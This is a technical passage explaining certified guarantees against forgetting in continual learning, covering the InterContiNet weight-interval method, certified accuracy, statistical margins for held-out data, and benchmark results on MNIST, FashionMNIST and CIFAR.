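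The chain also holds however the learner arrived at $\theta$, so long as the weights are inside the box. The later data may be mislabelled or even chosen to do harm, the learner may use any optimiser, any number of tasks may have followed, and training on the current one may be unfinished. The boxes need not come from InterContiNet either. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a new box for each task and intersect it with the previous ones, and the same argument applies because the intersection lies inside all of them.

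Wołczyk and colleagues nevertheless warn that a malicious dataset could in theory cause "arbitrarily large forgetting or complete loss of plasticity". The network can lose plasticity because a task can leave a box too small for it to learn anything more. But if a task already has a finite upper bound, no later dataset can raise it, so forgetting of that task cannot be arbitrarily large. The bound could still be very high from the start, which would permit a great deal of forgetting.

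### A ceiling is weaker than no increase

The box puts a fixed upper bound on an earlier task's loss, but this bound is above the trained loss whenever the box has any width that affects the loss. The box therefore doesn't meet the original requirement that the loss never exceed its value right after the network learned that task. In the example, later training could raise the loss from 0.127 to 0.220, a 73% increase, without leaving the box.

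Better bounds would not close this gap entirely. A box could meet the original requirement only if none of its networks had a higher loss than the trained one. Because training has just reduced that loss, moving away from the trained weights will usually raise it. A box centred on those weights could therefore have width only in directions where the loss is practically flat. To learn anything else, the network must be allowed some slack above the trained loss.

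An older method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), tries to meet the stricter demand. As *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) describes it, GEM keeps some examples from each old task and requires that no update increase the loss on any task's stored examples. It compares the gradient for the new task with the gradient for each old task's examples. If the angle between them is obtuse, an update that follows the new task's gradient would raise the loss on the old task, so GEM projects the new gradient to make every angle at most 90 degrees. A-GEM, a variant that needs less computation, checks only the average loss over a random sample of the stored examples.

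GEM's angle test uses only slopes, so it can miss an increase in loss caused by curvature over a step of finite length. It also covers only the stored examples. A weight box needs no stored examples, and its guarantee covers every old training example, but the limit is looser.

The method in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* guarantees that "the worst solution in the allowed parameter space will not get even worse", according to the paper's section on limitations. The abstract's claim of "full resilience against forgetting" is too strong.

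### Certified accuracy

A ceiling on cross-entropy is hard to interpret, and most users would rather know how many answers will stay right. An example is certified if its true class's lower logit limit is above every other class's upper limit:

$$\underline z_y>\overline z_i\quad\text{for every } i\neq y.$$

Every network in the box then classifies it correctly. The certified accuracy $\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}(T,\Theta)$ is the share of the task's examples that pass this test. The nesting argument works as before with the inequalities turned round, so for any later weights $\theta$,

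$$\mathrm{acc}(T_k,\theta)\ \ge\ \min_{\theta'\in\Theta_j}\mathrm{acc}(T_k,\theta')\ \ge\ \min_{\theta'\in\Theta_k}\mathrm{acc}(T_k,\theta')\ \ge\ \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}(T_k,\Theta_k).$$

*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026), which certifies weight boxes for models with uncertain weights, requires a little more than a positive margin. The true class's lowest logit must exceed every other class's highest logit by at least a chosen amount $\delta$. A positive $\delta$ leaves room for rounding errors.

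InterContiNet sets the floor relative to the accuracy that the network has reached. It shrinks the box until the certified accuracy is at least a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. Wołczyk and colleagues give a case from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, in the domain-incremental setting. The network has 95.3% accuracy after the first task. With the fraction set to 95%, the floor is

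$$0.95\times95.3\%\approx90.5\%.$$

For every 1,000 examples, the network gets 953 right at the end of the task, and about 905 of those are certified. Later training can cause new errors only on the other 48 or so. The certification also identifies which examples the 905 are, and every later network will get those same examples right.

InterContiNet uses running averages over the last few batches to decide when to stop shrinking the box, but these are only estimates. A strict floor requires a final count over the full training set with the finished box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues issue their certificates after the search for a box has ended, partly because the search may finish on a box that narrowly violates the requirement. In either case, the floor applies only to the examples counted, and extending it to new data requires a separate argument.

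Actual accuracy can stay far above the guaranteed minimum. When Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to only 5%, they could guarantee less than 5% accuracy on the first task, yet accuracy on it stayed above 90% throughout the five tasks. This is evidence of how ordinary training behaves inside a box, but the network had no protection against a worse outcome later.

Two conflicting examples can also lower the certified accuracy, for the same reason that they raise the loss bound. In the case with the single weight $w$, one network misclassifies the first example and another misclassifies the second, so neither example is certified and the certified accuracy is zero. But no network misclassifies both, so the true minimum accuracy is 50%.

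Certified accuracy is a count, so it changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The worst-case loss is a workable substitute, and a simple inequality connects the two. If an example is not certified, at least one wrong class has a worst-case logit as high as the true class's. Its worst-case loss is then at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. It follows that

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}(T,\Theta)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\hat\ell(T,\Theta)}{\log 2}.$$

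An average worst-case loss of 0.1 implies that at least 85% of the examples are certified. Counting the certified examples directly never gives a lower percentage, and it may give a much higher one, because a few examples with very large worst-case losses can account for most of the average.

### How much of the safe region the intervals miss

The example network is small enough for us to compare the certified region with the true one. If every weight has the same radius $r \le 1/3$, the lower end of the first logit is $1.5-4.5r+3r^2$ and the upper end of the second is $-0.5+4.5r$. The certified margin is the difference, $2-9r+3r^2$. The exact minimum margin, found by choosing a single set of weights that minimizes the difference between the logits, is $2-6r$.

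| Radius | Certified margin | Exact minimum margin | Loss bound | Exact worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.40 | 0.280 | 0.220 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.546 | 0.371 |
| 0.3 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.931 | 0.598 |

The intervals certify boxes up to a radius of about 0.242, where the certified margin reaches zero, but every network in the box classifies the input correctly up to a radius of 1/3. With eight weights, the largest certified box has only $(0.242/0.333)^8$, or about 8%, of the volume of the largest safe one. Rump's centre-radius formula, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for speed, gives a margin of $2-9r-6r^2$ and stops certifying at a radius of about 0.196.

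Most of this loss is avoidable. It comes from the dependency problem, since the two worst-case logits require opposite extremes of the first hidden unit. At a radius of 0.1, this contradiction accounts for the whole difference between 1.13 and 1.40. Bounding the difference between the logits directly, instead of bounding each logit and then subtracting, avoids the problem.

Gowal and colleagues do this for fixed weights and call it eliding the last layer. They first subtract one class's output weights from the other's, then multiply the result by the intervals of the last hidden layer. This method has since become standard in work on altered inputs. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) merges the subtraction with the last layer before computing any bounds, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval bound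 propagation as a way to find lower bounds on logit differences.

The same step works when the output weights are intervals. In the example at radius 0.1, the two classes' weights on the first hidden unit differ by something in $[0.9,1.1]-[0.9,1.1]=[-0.2,0.2]$, and those on the second by something in $[0.9,1.1]-[-1.1,-0.9]=[1.8,2.2]$. The hidden units lie in $[0.35,0.65]$ and $[0.85,1.15]$, so the smallest possible margin is

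$$-0.2\cdot0.65+1.8\cdot0.85=1.40,$$

which is exact. For a general radius the calculation gives $2-6r$, so the intervals now certify every radius below 1/3.

Wołczyk and colleagues and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues both define their worst-case logits from separate intervals, so neither group uses this improvement, though it would be easy to add. If $d_i$ is a lower bound on $z_y-z_i$, then $\log(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-d_i})$ bounds the loss by the same proof as before, and an example is certified when every $d_i$ is positive. This bound is never looser than the one from separate intervals. It requires an extra set of weight differences for each pair of a true class and another class, which adds little computation with ten classes but could matter with thousands.

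For a dense network with one hidden layer and a fixed input, each weight occurs only once in a logit difference, so every $d_i$ is exact. The test for a single example is then exact too, for any number of classes. With three or more classes, the loss bound may still be too high, because one rival class may score highest relative to the correct class when a hidden unit is large, and another when it is small. In deeper networks, the intervals are already too wide at the last hidden layer, and rearranging the final step cannot narrow them.

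## Does the guaranteed accuracy hold on new data?

The limits so far apply only to the old training examples that were checked with interval bounds, so they don't guarantee accuracy on examples the network has never seen. Counting the certified examples in a fresh sample and subtracting a margin for chance gives a lower bound on accuracy for new data. This bound holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

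### What a training-set count leaves out

Let $\ell(T_k,\theta)$ be the average loss on task $k$'s training examples, as before, and let $L_k(\theta)$ be the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, split forgetting on new data into three parts. For weights $\theta_k$ right after task $k$ and later weights $\theta$,

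$$L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_k)=\big[L_k(\theta)-\ell(T_k,\theta)\big]+\big[\ell(T_k,\theta)-\ell(T_k,\theta_k)\big]+\big[\ell(T_k,\theta_k)-L_k(\theta_k)\big].$$

A weight box with a training-set certificate limits forgetting only on the training examples. Forgetting on new examples also depends on how much the gap between performance on training and new examples changes as the network learns later tasks. Suppose a network classifies 98% of its training examples and 96% of new ones correctly after learning a task, but only 94% and 85% after later tasks. Training accuracy is still above a guaranteed floor of 93%, but accuracy on new examples has fallen by 11 points, because training accuracy fell by 4 points and the gap grew by 7.

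Guaranteed accuracy will probably be lower on new examples, because InterContiNet fits both the centre weights and the intervals around them to the training examples. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* states that its guarantees come from the training set and may miss a "non-negligible change" if the test data differ from it.

InterContiNet estimates accuracy with a running average over batches, which adds a smaller uncertainty. The MNIST experiments use batches of 128 images, so an average over five batches would cover 640 images and, near 90% accuracy, have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Training also stops the first time the estimate passes the threshold, so a lucky run of batches can end it too early. Counting the correct answers on all the training examples after training stops removes this uncertainty, but accuracy on new examples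 can still differ.

Zheng and colleagues bound forgetting on new data without a box. Their bounds apply to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, but they hold on average over random training sets and require the loss to be smooth in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), also without a box, gives bounds for any model and any distribution of tasks. It uses the PAC-Bayes framework, which limits the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution over weights. Neither result gives a guarantee that covers every network in a region.

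### Subtracting a margin for chance

Fix a box $\Theta$, and let $p$ be the probability that the intervals certify a new example. Nobody can observe $p$, but the share $\hat p$ of certified examples among $N$ held-out ones estimates it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct such estimates with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent quantities with a known range. A certificate is either 0 or 1, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

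$$p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\log(1/\alpha)\approx3.0$. The margin is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 held-out examples and 3.9 points for 1,000. If the intervals certify 9,000 of 10,000 examples, the floor on new data is 88.8%. The 95% refers to the draw of the held-out sample, so at most one sample in twenty would give a floor that is too high.

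Tasks in the usual benchmarks typically have fewer than 10,000 test examples. MNIST has 10,000 test images in total, so each two-digit task has about 2,000, which gives a margin of 2.7 points per task.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a correction from Chebyshev's inequality, $\sqrt{\sigma^2/(N\alpha)}$, which needs only a finite variance $\sigma^2$. The variance is usually unknown, but for a quantity that is either 0 or 1 it is at most 1/4. Their third correction uses the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are approximately normal. It gives a margin of $1.645\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt N$ at 95% confidence, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the sample.

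For certified accuracy, computing the exact limit is better than using any of these. A computer can do this because the number of certified examples follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this calculation for ordinary test errors, and *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies it to the number of fresh samples that fall outside a computed set. The table gives the margin in percentage points for three possible counts.

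| Method, at 95% confidence | 900 of 1,000 certified | 9,000 of 10,000 certified | 1,000 of 1,000 certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, with variance 1/4 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Hoeffding | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Exact binomial | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Central limit theorem | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column shows why the central limit version is only an approximation. If every held-out example passes, the estimated standard deviation and the margin are both zero, even though 1,000 passing examples can't prove that no failure exists. The normal curve fits a binomial distribution poorly near 0% and 100%, and a good certificate should have a pass rate near 100%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that this version is only asymptotic and restrict their formal guarantees to bounded measures such as accuracy.

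Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a sample may miss rare but very large losses. If one example in a million has a loss of a million, such examples add 1 to the average loss, but a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest clipping the loss. With a cap of 5, Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 examples is 0.06, but the guarantee then applies only to the clipped loss.

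### Why one margin covers every network in the box

As printed, the inequality of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues concerns the sample average of one updated network, which is not enough for a guarantee that covers all future training. A box contains infinitely many networks, and even with 95% confidence in each one separately, the held-out sample may be misleading for some of them. Later training might end at one of these, especially if whoever runs it has seen the sample.

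The interval certificate avoids this problem because it depends on the box and the example, and not on which network someone eventually picks. If the intervals certify an example, every network in the box classifies it correctly. Each network's accuracy on new data, $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$, is therefore at least $p$, and

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta)\ \ge\ p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2N}}\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

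The first inequality always holds. Only the second depends on chance, and it does not involve $\theta$, so applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to $p$, covers every network in the box. Even an adversary who knew the held-out sample could not find a network in the box whose accuracy falls below the floor, unless the sample was among the 5% for which the second inequality fails.

Without the certificate, the usual approach divides the risk of error among all the candidate networks. For a finite set of $H$ candidates, Langford's version replaces $\log(1/\alpha)$ with $\log H+\log(1/\alpha)$. If a network has a million weights and each can take only two values, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. The margin with 10,000 examples would then be about 590 percentage points, which is useless. Interval bounds have a different drawback, which is that $p$ may be far below the accuracy of any actual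 network.

The learner can delete the held-out examples after the count, because later boxes lie inside this one and the floor still holds for them. Each task needs its own sample, though, and any of these samples could be unrepresentative. With five tasks at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one floor is wrong could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, each task needs 99% confidence, which raises Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 examples from 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

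### When the margin is valid

The held-out sample can be used only after the box is final, so it must be kept out of both the network's training and the search for the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for an evaluation set held out during training, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for the search. A certificate computed on that dataset covers only the examples in it.

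Such a search can distort the count. If 1,000 boxes each certified exactly 90% of new examples, and their counts on a sample of 1,000 examples varied independently, the best-looking box would show about 93%. Real boxes from one search resemble each other, so the effect should be smaller, but the simple margin no longer accounts for it. The solution is to count on a sample that played no part in the search, which can use any other data.

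The held-out examples must also be independent draws. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. Suppose 10,000 digits come from 100 randomly chosen writers, and the intervals certify either all of a writer's digits or none. The sample then carries only as much information as 100 independent draws, and the margin is 12 points instead of 1.2. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the same requirement rules out choosing evaluation examples by a heuristic, such as how typical they look.

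Finally, the new examples must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A box certified on handwritten digits from one country has no guaranteed floor on digits from another. If 95% of future examples follow the old distribution and the rest could be anything, a floor of 88.8% falls to $0.95\times88.8\%$, or about 84.3%. This is a serious restriction in continual learning, where people often retrain a network because its inputs have changed.

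### Choosing among several boxes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes during one search because the largest is not always the best for learning the next task. For split MNIST, they run 200 steps and save a box every 20 steps, for a total of ten. Later training may end up in any of these boxes, so all ten guaranteed minimum accuracies have to hold at once.

The simplest solution is to allow each box a tenth of the total risk. Hoeffding's margin with 10,000 examples becomes

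$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(10/0.05)}{2\times10{,}000}}\approx0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Getting back to 1.2 points would take about 17,700 examples. The cost grows slowly with the number of boxes: for split CIFAR-10, where the authors save a box every two steps, a hundred boxes would need a margin of 1.9 points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses the same combination of Hoeffding's inequality and shared risk to choose among candidate settings, and likewise finds that a finer grid of candidates requires a larger sample.

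*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to avoid this higher threshold when the aim is only to check a target chosen in advance, such as 85%. The method, fixed-sequence testing, takes the boxes in a fixed order, tests each at the full 5% risk, and stops at the first failure. To approve any bad box, it must first approve the earliest bad box on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With 10,000 examples, each box then needs to reach a certified accuracy of 86.2% on the sample instead of 86.6%.

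Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one may stop the procedure early. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends starting with the candidates most likely to pass. For nested boxes, this means starting with the smallest, because a larger box has wider output intervals and cannot certify more examples.

### Certifying the training algorithm instead

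*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses weight intervals to bound the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's expected loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The bound is based on stability. Training is stable if replacing one example barely changes the trained network's losses, in which case the network cannot depend much on the particular examples it saw.

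The stability measurement starts with Abstract Gradient Training, which passes intervals through the training steps to compute a box that contains every network the training algorithm could have produced if up to $k$ of its $n$ training examples had been different. Interval propagation then bounds how much the loss on any given example can vary within that box.

This gives the stability $\epsilon(S)$ for one training set $S$, but the observed set may be unusually stable. To account for this, the stability of every possible training set is multiplied by $e^{-\beta}$ once for each example in which that set differs from $S$, and $B_\beta(S)$ is the largest result.

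Replacing one example changes $B_\beta$ by a factor of at most $e^\beta$, so its value on the observed set is informative about its value on other random sets. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the observed set $S_{\text{obs}}$,

$$\mathbb E_S[\text{generalization gap}]\ \le\ B_\beta(S_{\text{obs}})\,\exp\!\Big(\beta\sqrt{\tfrac n2\log\tfrac1\alpha}+\tfrac{n\beta^2}{8}\Big).$$

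With the default $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any $n$. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex or smooth, but the bound is finite only if the interval calculation gives a finite range for the loss.

The left side is an average over all the training sets the algorithm might have received, so bounding it does not limit the gap for the network actually trained. An appendix gives a bound for that network, but it is much looser. With 500 training examples at 95% confidence, it multiplies the widest certified range of the loss by about 56.

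One version of the result estimates stability from a validation sample. The boxes are fixed before the sample is examined. A concentration inequality that uses the observed variance is then applied, with the allowed probability of error divided among the boxes. The argument is the same as in the previous sections, since each loss range depends on a box and an example and holds for every network in the box.

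The experiments are small. Most train on 500 examples and validate on 500 or 1,000, using networks such as one with a hidden layer of 16 units on top of features from an image or language model. The bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones, but they loosen as networks get deeper. The theorem is more useful for judging a training procedure than for measuring the accuracy of one finished network. For a finished network, testing on 1,000 fresh examples gives a lower bound 3.9 points below the measured accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality.

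The theorem also does not limit forgetting. Its boxes contain the networks that different training data would have produced, whereas a box for continual learning contains the networks that later training may reach. In the split by Zheng and colleagues, the theorem applies to the gap right after a task. Extending it to the gap after later tasks would require passing the intervals through all the later training, but the data for that training do not yet exist when the guarantee is needed.

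## How does InterContiNet train inside a shrinking box of weights?

The guarantees hold for any box of weights, but a useful box must be narrow enough for the intervals to certify many of the old examples and wide enough to leave the network room to learn. InterContiNet (Wołczyk et al., 2022) chooses a box for each task by gradient descent, starting with a wide box and narrowing it until the intervals certify enough of the task's examples.

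### Centres first, then radii

The algorithm stores a centre $W$ and a radius $\varepsilon$ for every weight, so the weight's interval runs from $W-\varepsilon$ to $W+\varepsilon$. Training on each task has two phases:

1. Gradient descent lowers the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the centres, without any interval arithmetic. From the second task on, each centre must stay inside the interval that the previous task left.
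2. The algorithm freezes the centres and sets each radius to the largest value that fits inside the old interval. (For the first task, the user picks a starting radius.) Gradient descent then lowers the worst-case loss by changing only the radii. It stops when the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary training accuracy.

The network that makes predictions is the one at the centres. The box only limits where later training may move it.

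Training must stop early, because the worst-case loss would otherwise keep falling until every radius was zero. The algorithm uses the accuracy test in place of the formal problem's minimum size, so it finds a box that passes the test but may be much smaller than the largest one that would. One set of centres may also allow much wider certified intervals than another with the same ordinary loss, but the first phase does not favour the better set.

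### Keeping the new interval inside the old one

Write $W^*$ and $\varepsilon^*$ for a weight's centre and radius after the previous task. InterContiNet computes the new ones from two unrestricted numbers, $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$W=W^*+\tanh(\mu)\,\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon=\sigma(\nu)\,\min\big(W^*+\varepsilon^*-W,\ \ W-(W^*-\varepsilon^*)\big).$$

Tanh gives values between −1 and 1, so the new centre lies inside the old interval. The sigmoid $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, so the new radius never exceeds the distance from the centre to the nearer end. Gradient descent can therefore change $\mu$ and $\nu$ freely without leaving the old box, so no projection is needed.

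Suppose the old interval is $[0.4,0.6]$, so $W^*=0.5$ and $\varepsilon^*=0.1$, and the first phase moves the centre to 0.55. The upper end is now 0.05 away and the lower end 0.15 away, so the largest radius that keeps the new interval inside the old one is 0.05. If the second phase ends with $\sigma(\nu)=0.8$, the radius is 0.04 and the new interval is $[0.51,0.59]$. Using 80% of the old radius would give $[0.47,0.63]$, which extends beyond the old interval.

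The new interval is only 40% as wide as the old one, and most of the loss comes from symmetry rather than certification. The algorithm keeps each interval centred on the trained weight, so moving the centre halfway to one end halved the width. The guarantee does not require symmetry, so another algorithm could keep all of $[0.4,0.6]$ with the trained weight at 0.55, if the new task's certificate allowed it. If every task after the first reduced a radius to 40% in this way, the radius would be 2.6% of its original value after five tasks and about 0.000003% after twenty.

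Radii can never grow back. If training on a task pulls the weight towards 0.7, the centre of the weight's interval ends up just below 0.6, with almost no radius. The weight then cannot move to 0.45 for a later task, even though that value was inside the interval left by the earlier tasks.

Learning also slows as the intervals shrink. Near the old centre, the slope of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $\varepsilon^*$ times the slope with respect to the weight, and a change in $\mu$ moves the weight by $\varepsilon^*$ times that change. One step therefore moves the weight $(\varepsilon^*)^2$ times as far as ordinary training would at the same learning rate, or a hundredth as far when the old radius is 0.1. Raising the learning rate can compensate, but no single rate suits weights with very different radii.

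### Stability against plasticity

The chosen fraction, or threshold, controls how much the network can forget and how much it can still learn. Suppose a network classifies 960 of 1,000 training examples correctly and the widest box certifies 300 of them. With a threshold of 90%, the radii must shrink until the intervals certify 864 examples, while a threshold of 50% lets them stop shrinking at 480, which leaves more room for the next task.

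Wołczyk and colleagues tested several thresholds on FashionMNIST in the domain-incremental setting. They tracked accuracy on the current task, accuracy on the first task and the sum of the radii. Higher thresholds reduced forgetting, but the box shrank faster and the network learned later tasks less well. Even the highest threshold left some room for learning.

They used the sum of the radii because the volume of the box drops to zero as soon as one weight becomes fixed. Volume would also be awkward because the network in this experiment has 475,202 weights, so shrinking every radius by 1% would divide the volume by about $10^{2074}$.

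But the sum can stay large even when the useful weights have lost much of their room to change. About two thirds of the weights are in the first layer, and those connected to pixels that are always black keep their wide intervals however much the intervals of the useful weights shrink. Accuracy on the current task is better evidence that the network can still learn.

### Memory and time

InterContiNet stores two extra numbers per weight, the previous centre and radius. For the FashionMNIST network, this takes about 3.8 megabytes at four bytes per number, enough to store about 4,800 of the images at one byte per pixel. The amount does not grow with the number of tasks. The online version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs the same amount, since it stores the last weights and their importance.

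The centre phase needs no interval arithmetic. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed the algorithm on two split MNIST tasks, the radius phase took 52 of the 70 seconds, although Wołczyk and colleagues describe it as a small part of training. Plain gradient descent took 16 seconds in total.

### Results on digits and clothing

The 2022 experiments compared InterContiNet with other methods that store no old examples. For split MNIST and split FashionMNIST, the network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on each of five tasks. The results are averages over five runs.

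On split MNIST, InterContiNet's average accuracy after the final task was 98.93% in the task-incremental setting, the highest of any continual-learning method tested. In the domain-incremental setting it was 77.77%, close to EWC's 76.90% but below the 84.41% of Memory Aware Synapses, another penalty method. In the class-incremental setting it was 40.73%, about twice EWC's score but below the 49.37% of learning without forgetting (LwF).

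The table gives the corresponding accuracies, in per cent, for FashionMNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Dataset and setting | Plain gradient descent | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, task | 92.22 | 97.53 | 98.10 | 98.37 | 97.98 |
| FashionMNIST, domain | 82.77 | 92.12 | 88.63 | 92.65 | 96.39 |
| FashionMNIST, class | 19.91 | 19.90 | 39.51 | 35.11 | 82.54 |
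| CIFAR-10, task | 64.74 | 67.33 | 93.03 | 72.64 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.22 | 70.26 | 76.97 | 69.48 | 90.54 |
| CIFAR-10, class | 15.56 | 11.83 | 13.89 | 19.07 | 82.72 |

On FashionMNIST, InterContiNet did well in the first two settings. Its domain-incremental score of 92.65% equaled that of a simple penalty that ties every weight equally strongly to its old value. This is a respectable result because the penalty doesn't guarantee a limit on forgetting.

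The task-incremental scores depend partly on the output layers. Each task has its own output layer, or head, and the paper's appendix states that InterContiNet places no intervals on the heads' weights. The guarantee still holds because later training never changes an old task's head. But each new task gets unconstrained output weights, even if the shared layers can barely change. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that this is why the method does best in this setting. The comparison is fair because the other methods also had separate heads, but the scores are a poor measure of how much useful freedom remains inside the box.

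### Why the class-incremental scores are low

On split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, the threshold was 80%. If every box met it, no task could later lose more than a fifth of the accuracy it had right after training, apart from small differences between training and test data. A final average of 40.73% then implies that the accuracy right after each task averaged at most

$$40.73\%\,/\,0.8\approx51\%.$$

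If the network learned the first two digits almost perfectly, it averaged at most about 39% on the other four pairs just after training on them. The same calculation for FashionMNIST, where the threshold was 90%, gives upper limits of 39% overall and about 24% on the four later tasks. So if the guarantees held, these networks mostly failed to learn new classes. Plain gradient descent instead learns each new pair and forgets the old ones.

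The single ten-way output layer makes this failure likely. After training on 0s and 1s, all weights in the box give 2 a lower logit than the true digit on every certified image. To learn 2 inside that box, the network must raise the same logit on the new images.

InterContiNet still did much better than EWC in this setting. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute part of the difference to having all ten outputs from the start, which they think indirectly constrains the output layer in InterContiNet and LwF but affects the other methods less.

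### Results on photographs

For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, because it works without batch normalisation. InterContiNet scored 72.64% in the task-incremental setting, while LwF scored 93.03%, close to the score from training on all the tasks together. The researchers suspect that penalising changes in outputs suits this problem better than restricting the weights.

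In the domain-incremental setting, InterContiNet did no better than plain gradient descent. In the class-incremental setting, it scored highest among the continual-learning methods, but its score of 19.07% is what a network would get by performing well on one of the five tasks and failing on the other four.

A longer experiment divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each, with a separate head for each task. InterContiNet performed about as well as the other methods that restrict weights, and it was still learning new tasks at the end. LwF again did far better. The original paper shows these results only as a graph, but *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) gives InterContiNet's average accuracy as 42.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five classes.

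### How much accuracy did these runs guarantee?

The threshold sets the guaranteed minimum as a fraction of the accuracy achieved. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the threshold. This limit matters for the settings that Wołczyk and colleagues report.

| Dataset and setting | Threshold | Random guessing | Starting radius | Radius learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
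| MNIST, task | 90% | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| MNIST, domain | 80% | 50% | 1 | 1000 |
| MNIST, class | 80% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST, task | 90% | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST, domain | 80% | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| FashionMNIST, class | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, task | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | $10^{-10}$ |
| CIFAR-10, class | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ |
| CIFAR-100, task | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 100 |

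On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a task that the network learns well gets a guaranteed minimum accuracy far above chance. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm's target for this minimum is at most 10%. Guessing would give 50% in the task-incremental and domain-incremental settings, where each task has two classes. In the class-incremental setting, the target is also below chance unless training accuracy is perfect. On CIFAR-100, the target is at most 5%, a quarter of what guessing would achieve.

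The measured 72.64% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a guaranteed accuracy. It shows that a network trained inside the box happened to keep much of its accuracy, as in the FashionMNIST run with a 5% threshold. The threshold does not rule out later training that leaves the network at 10% accuracy. The CIFAR experiments are evidence about weight intervals as a heuristic for reducing forgetting, but they do not show that useful guarantees are possible on photographs.

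The threshold was tuned together with the learning rates. If the goal was the highest average accuracy, this would favour low thresholds, since average accuracy does not measure the guarantee. The threshold of 10% may have been chosen because stricter ones left too little room to learn.

As printed, the algorithm stops shrinking the radii after a fixed number of epochs and returns the current box, even if the certified accuracy is still below the low threshold. The paper's main results are measured accuracies, not counts of certified examples in the final boxes.

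### Learning rates from 1000 to $10^{-20}$

The radius learning rates in the table range over 23 orders of magnitude, but the large ones initially change the radii much less than their size suggests. Wołczyk and colleagues reset $\nu$ to 5 after each task. At that value, $\sigma(\nu)$ is about 0.993, so the radii start close to their maximum. The sigmoid is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0066, which reduces both the gradient for $\nu$ and the effect of a change in $\nu$ on the radius. If the largest possible radius is 1, a learning rate of 1000 for $\nu$ initially acts like a rate of about 0.04 for the radius.

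The tiny learning rates are harder to explain. To roughly halve a radius, $\nu$ has to fall from 5 to 0. At a learning rate of $10^{-20}$, the gradients over all the training steps must add up to $5\times10^{20}$. If the gradients were of ordinary size, the radii hardly moved during the second phase, and the box may have certified few examples or none.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute the extreme learning rates to numerical instability. Interval bounds can be very loose even for moderately large networks, which makes the worst-case loss and its gradients enormous, so only a tiny learning rate keeps the weight updates under control. Krukowski, Miksa and colleagues (2025) also point out in *InTAct* that the bounds widen exponentially with depth.

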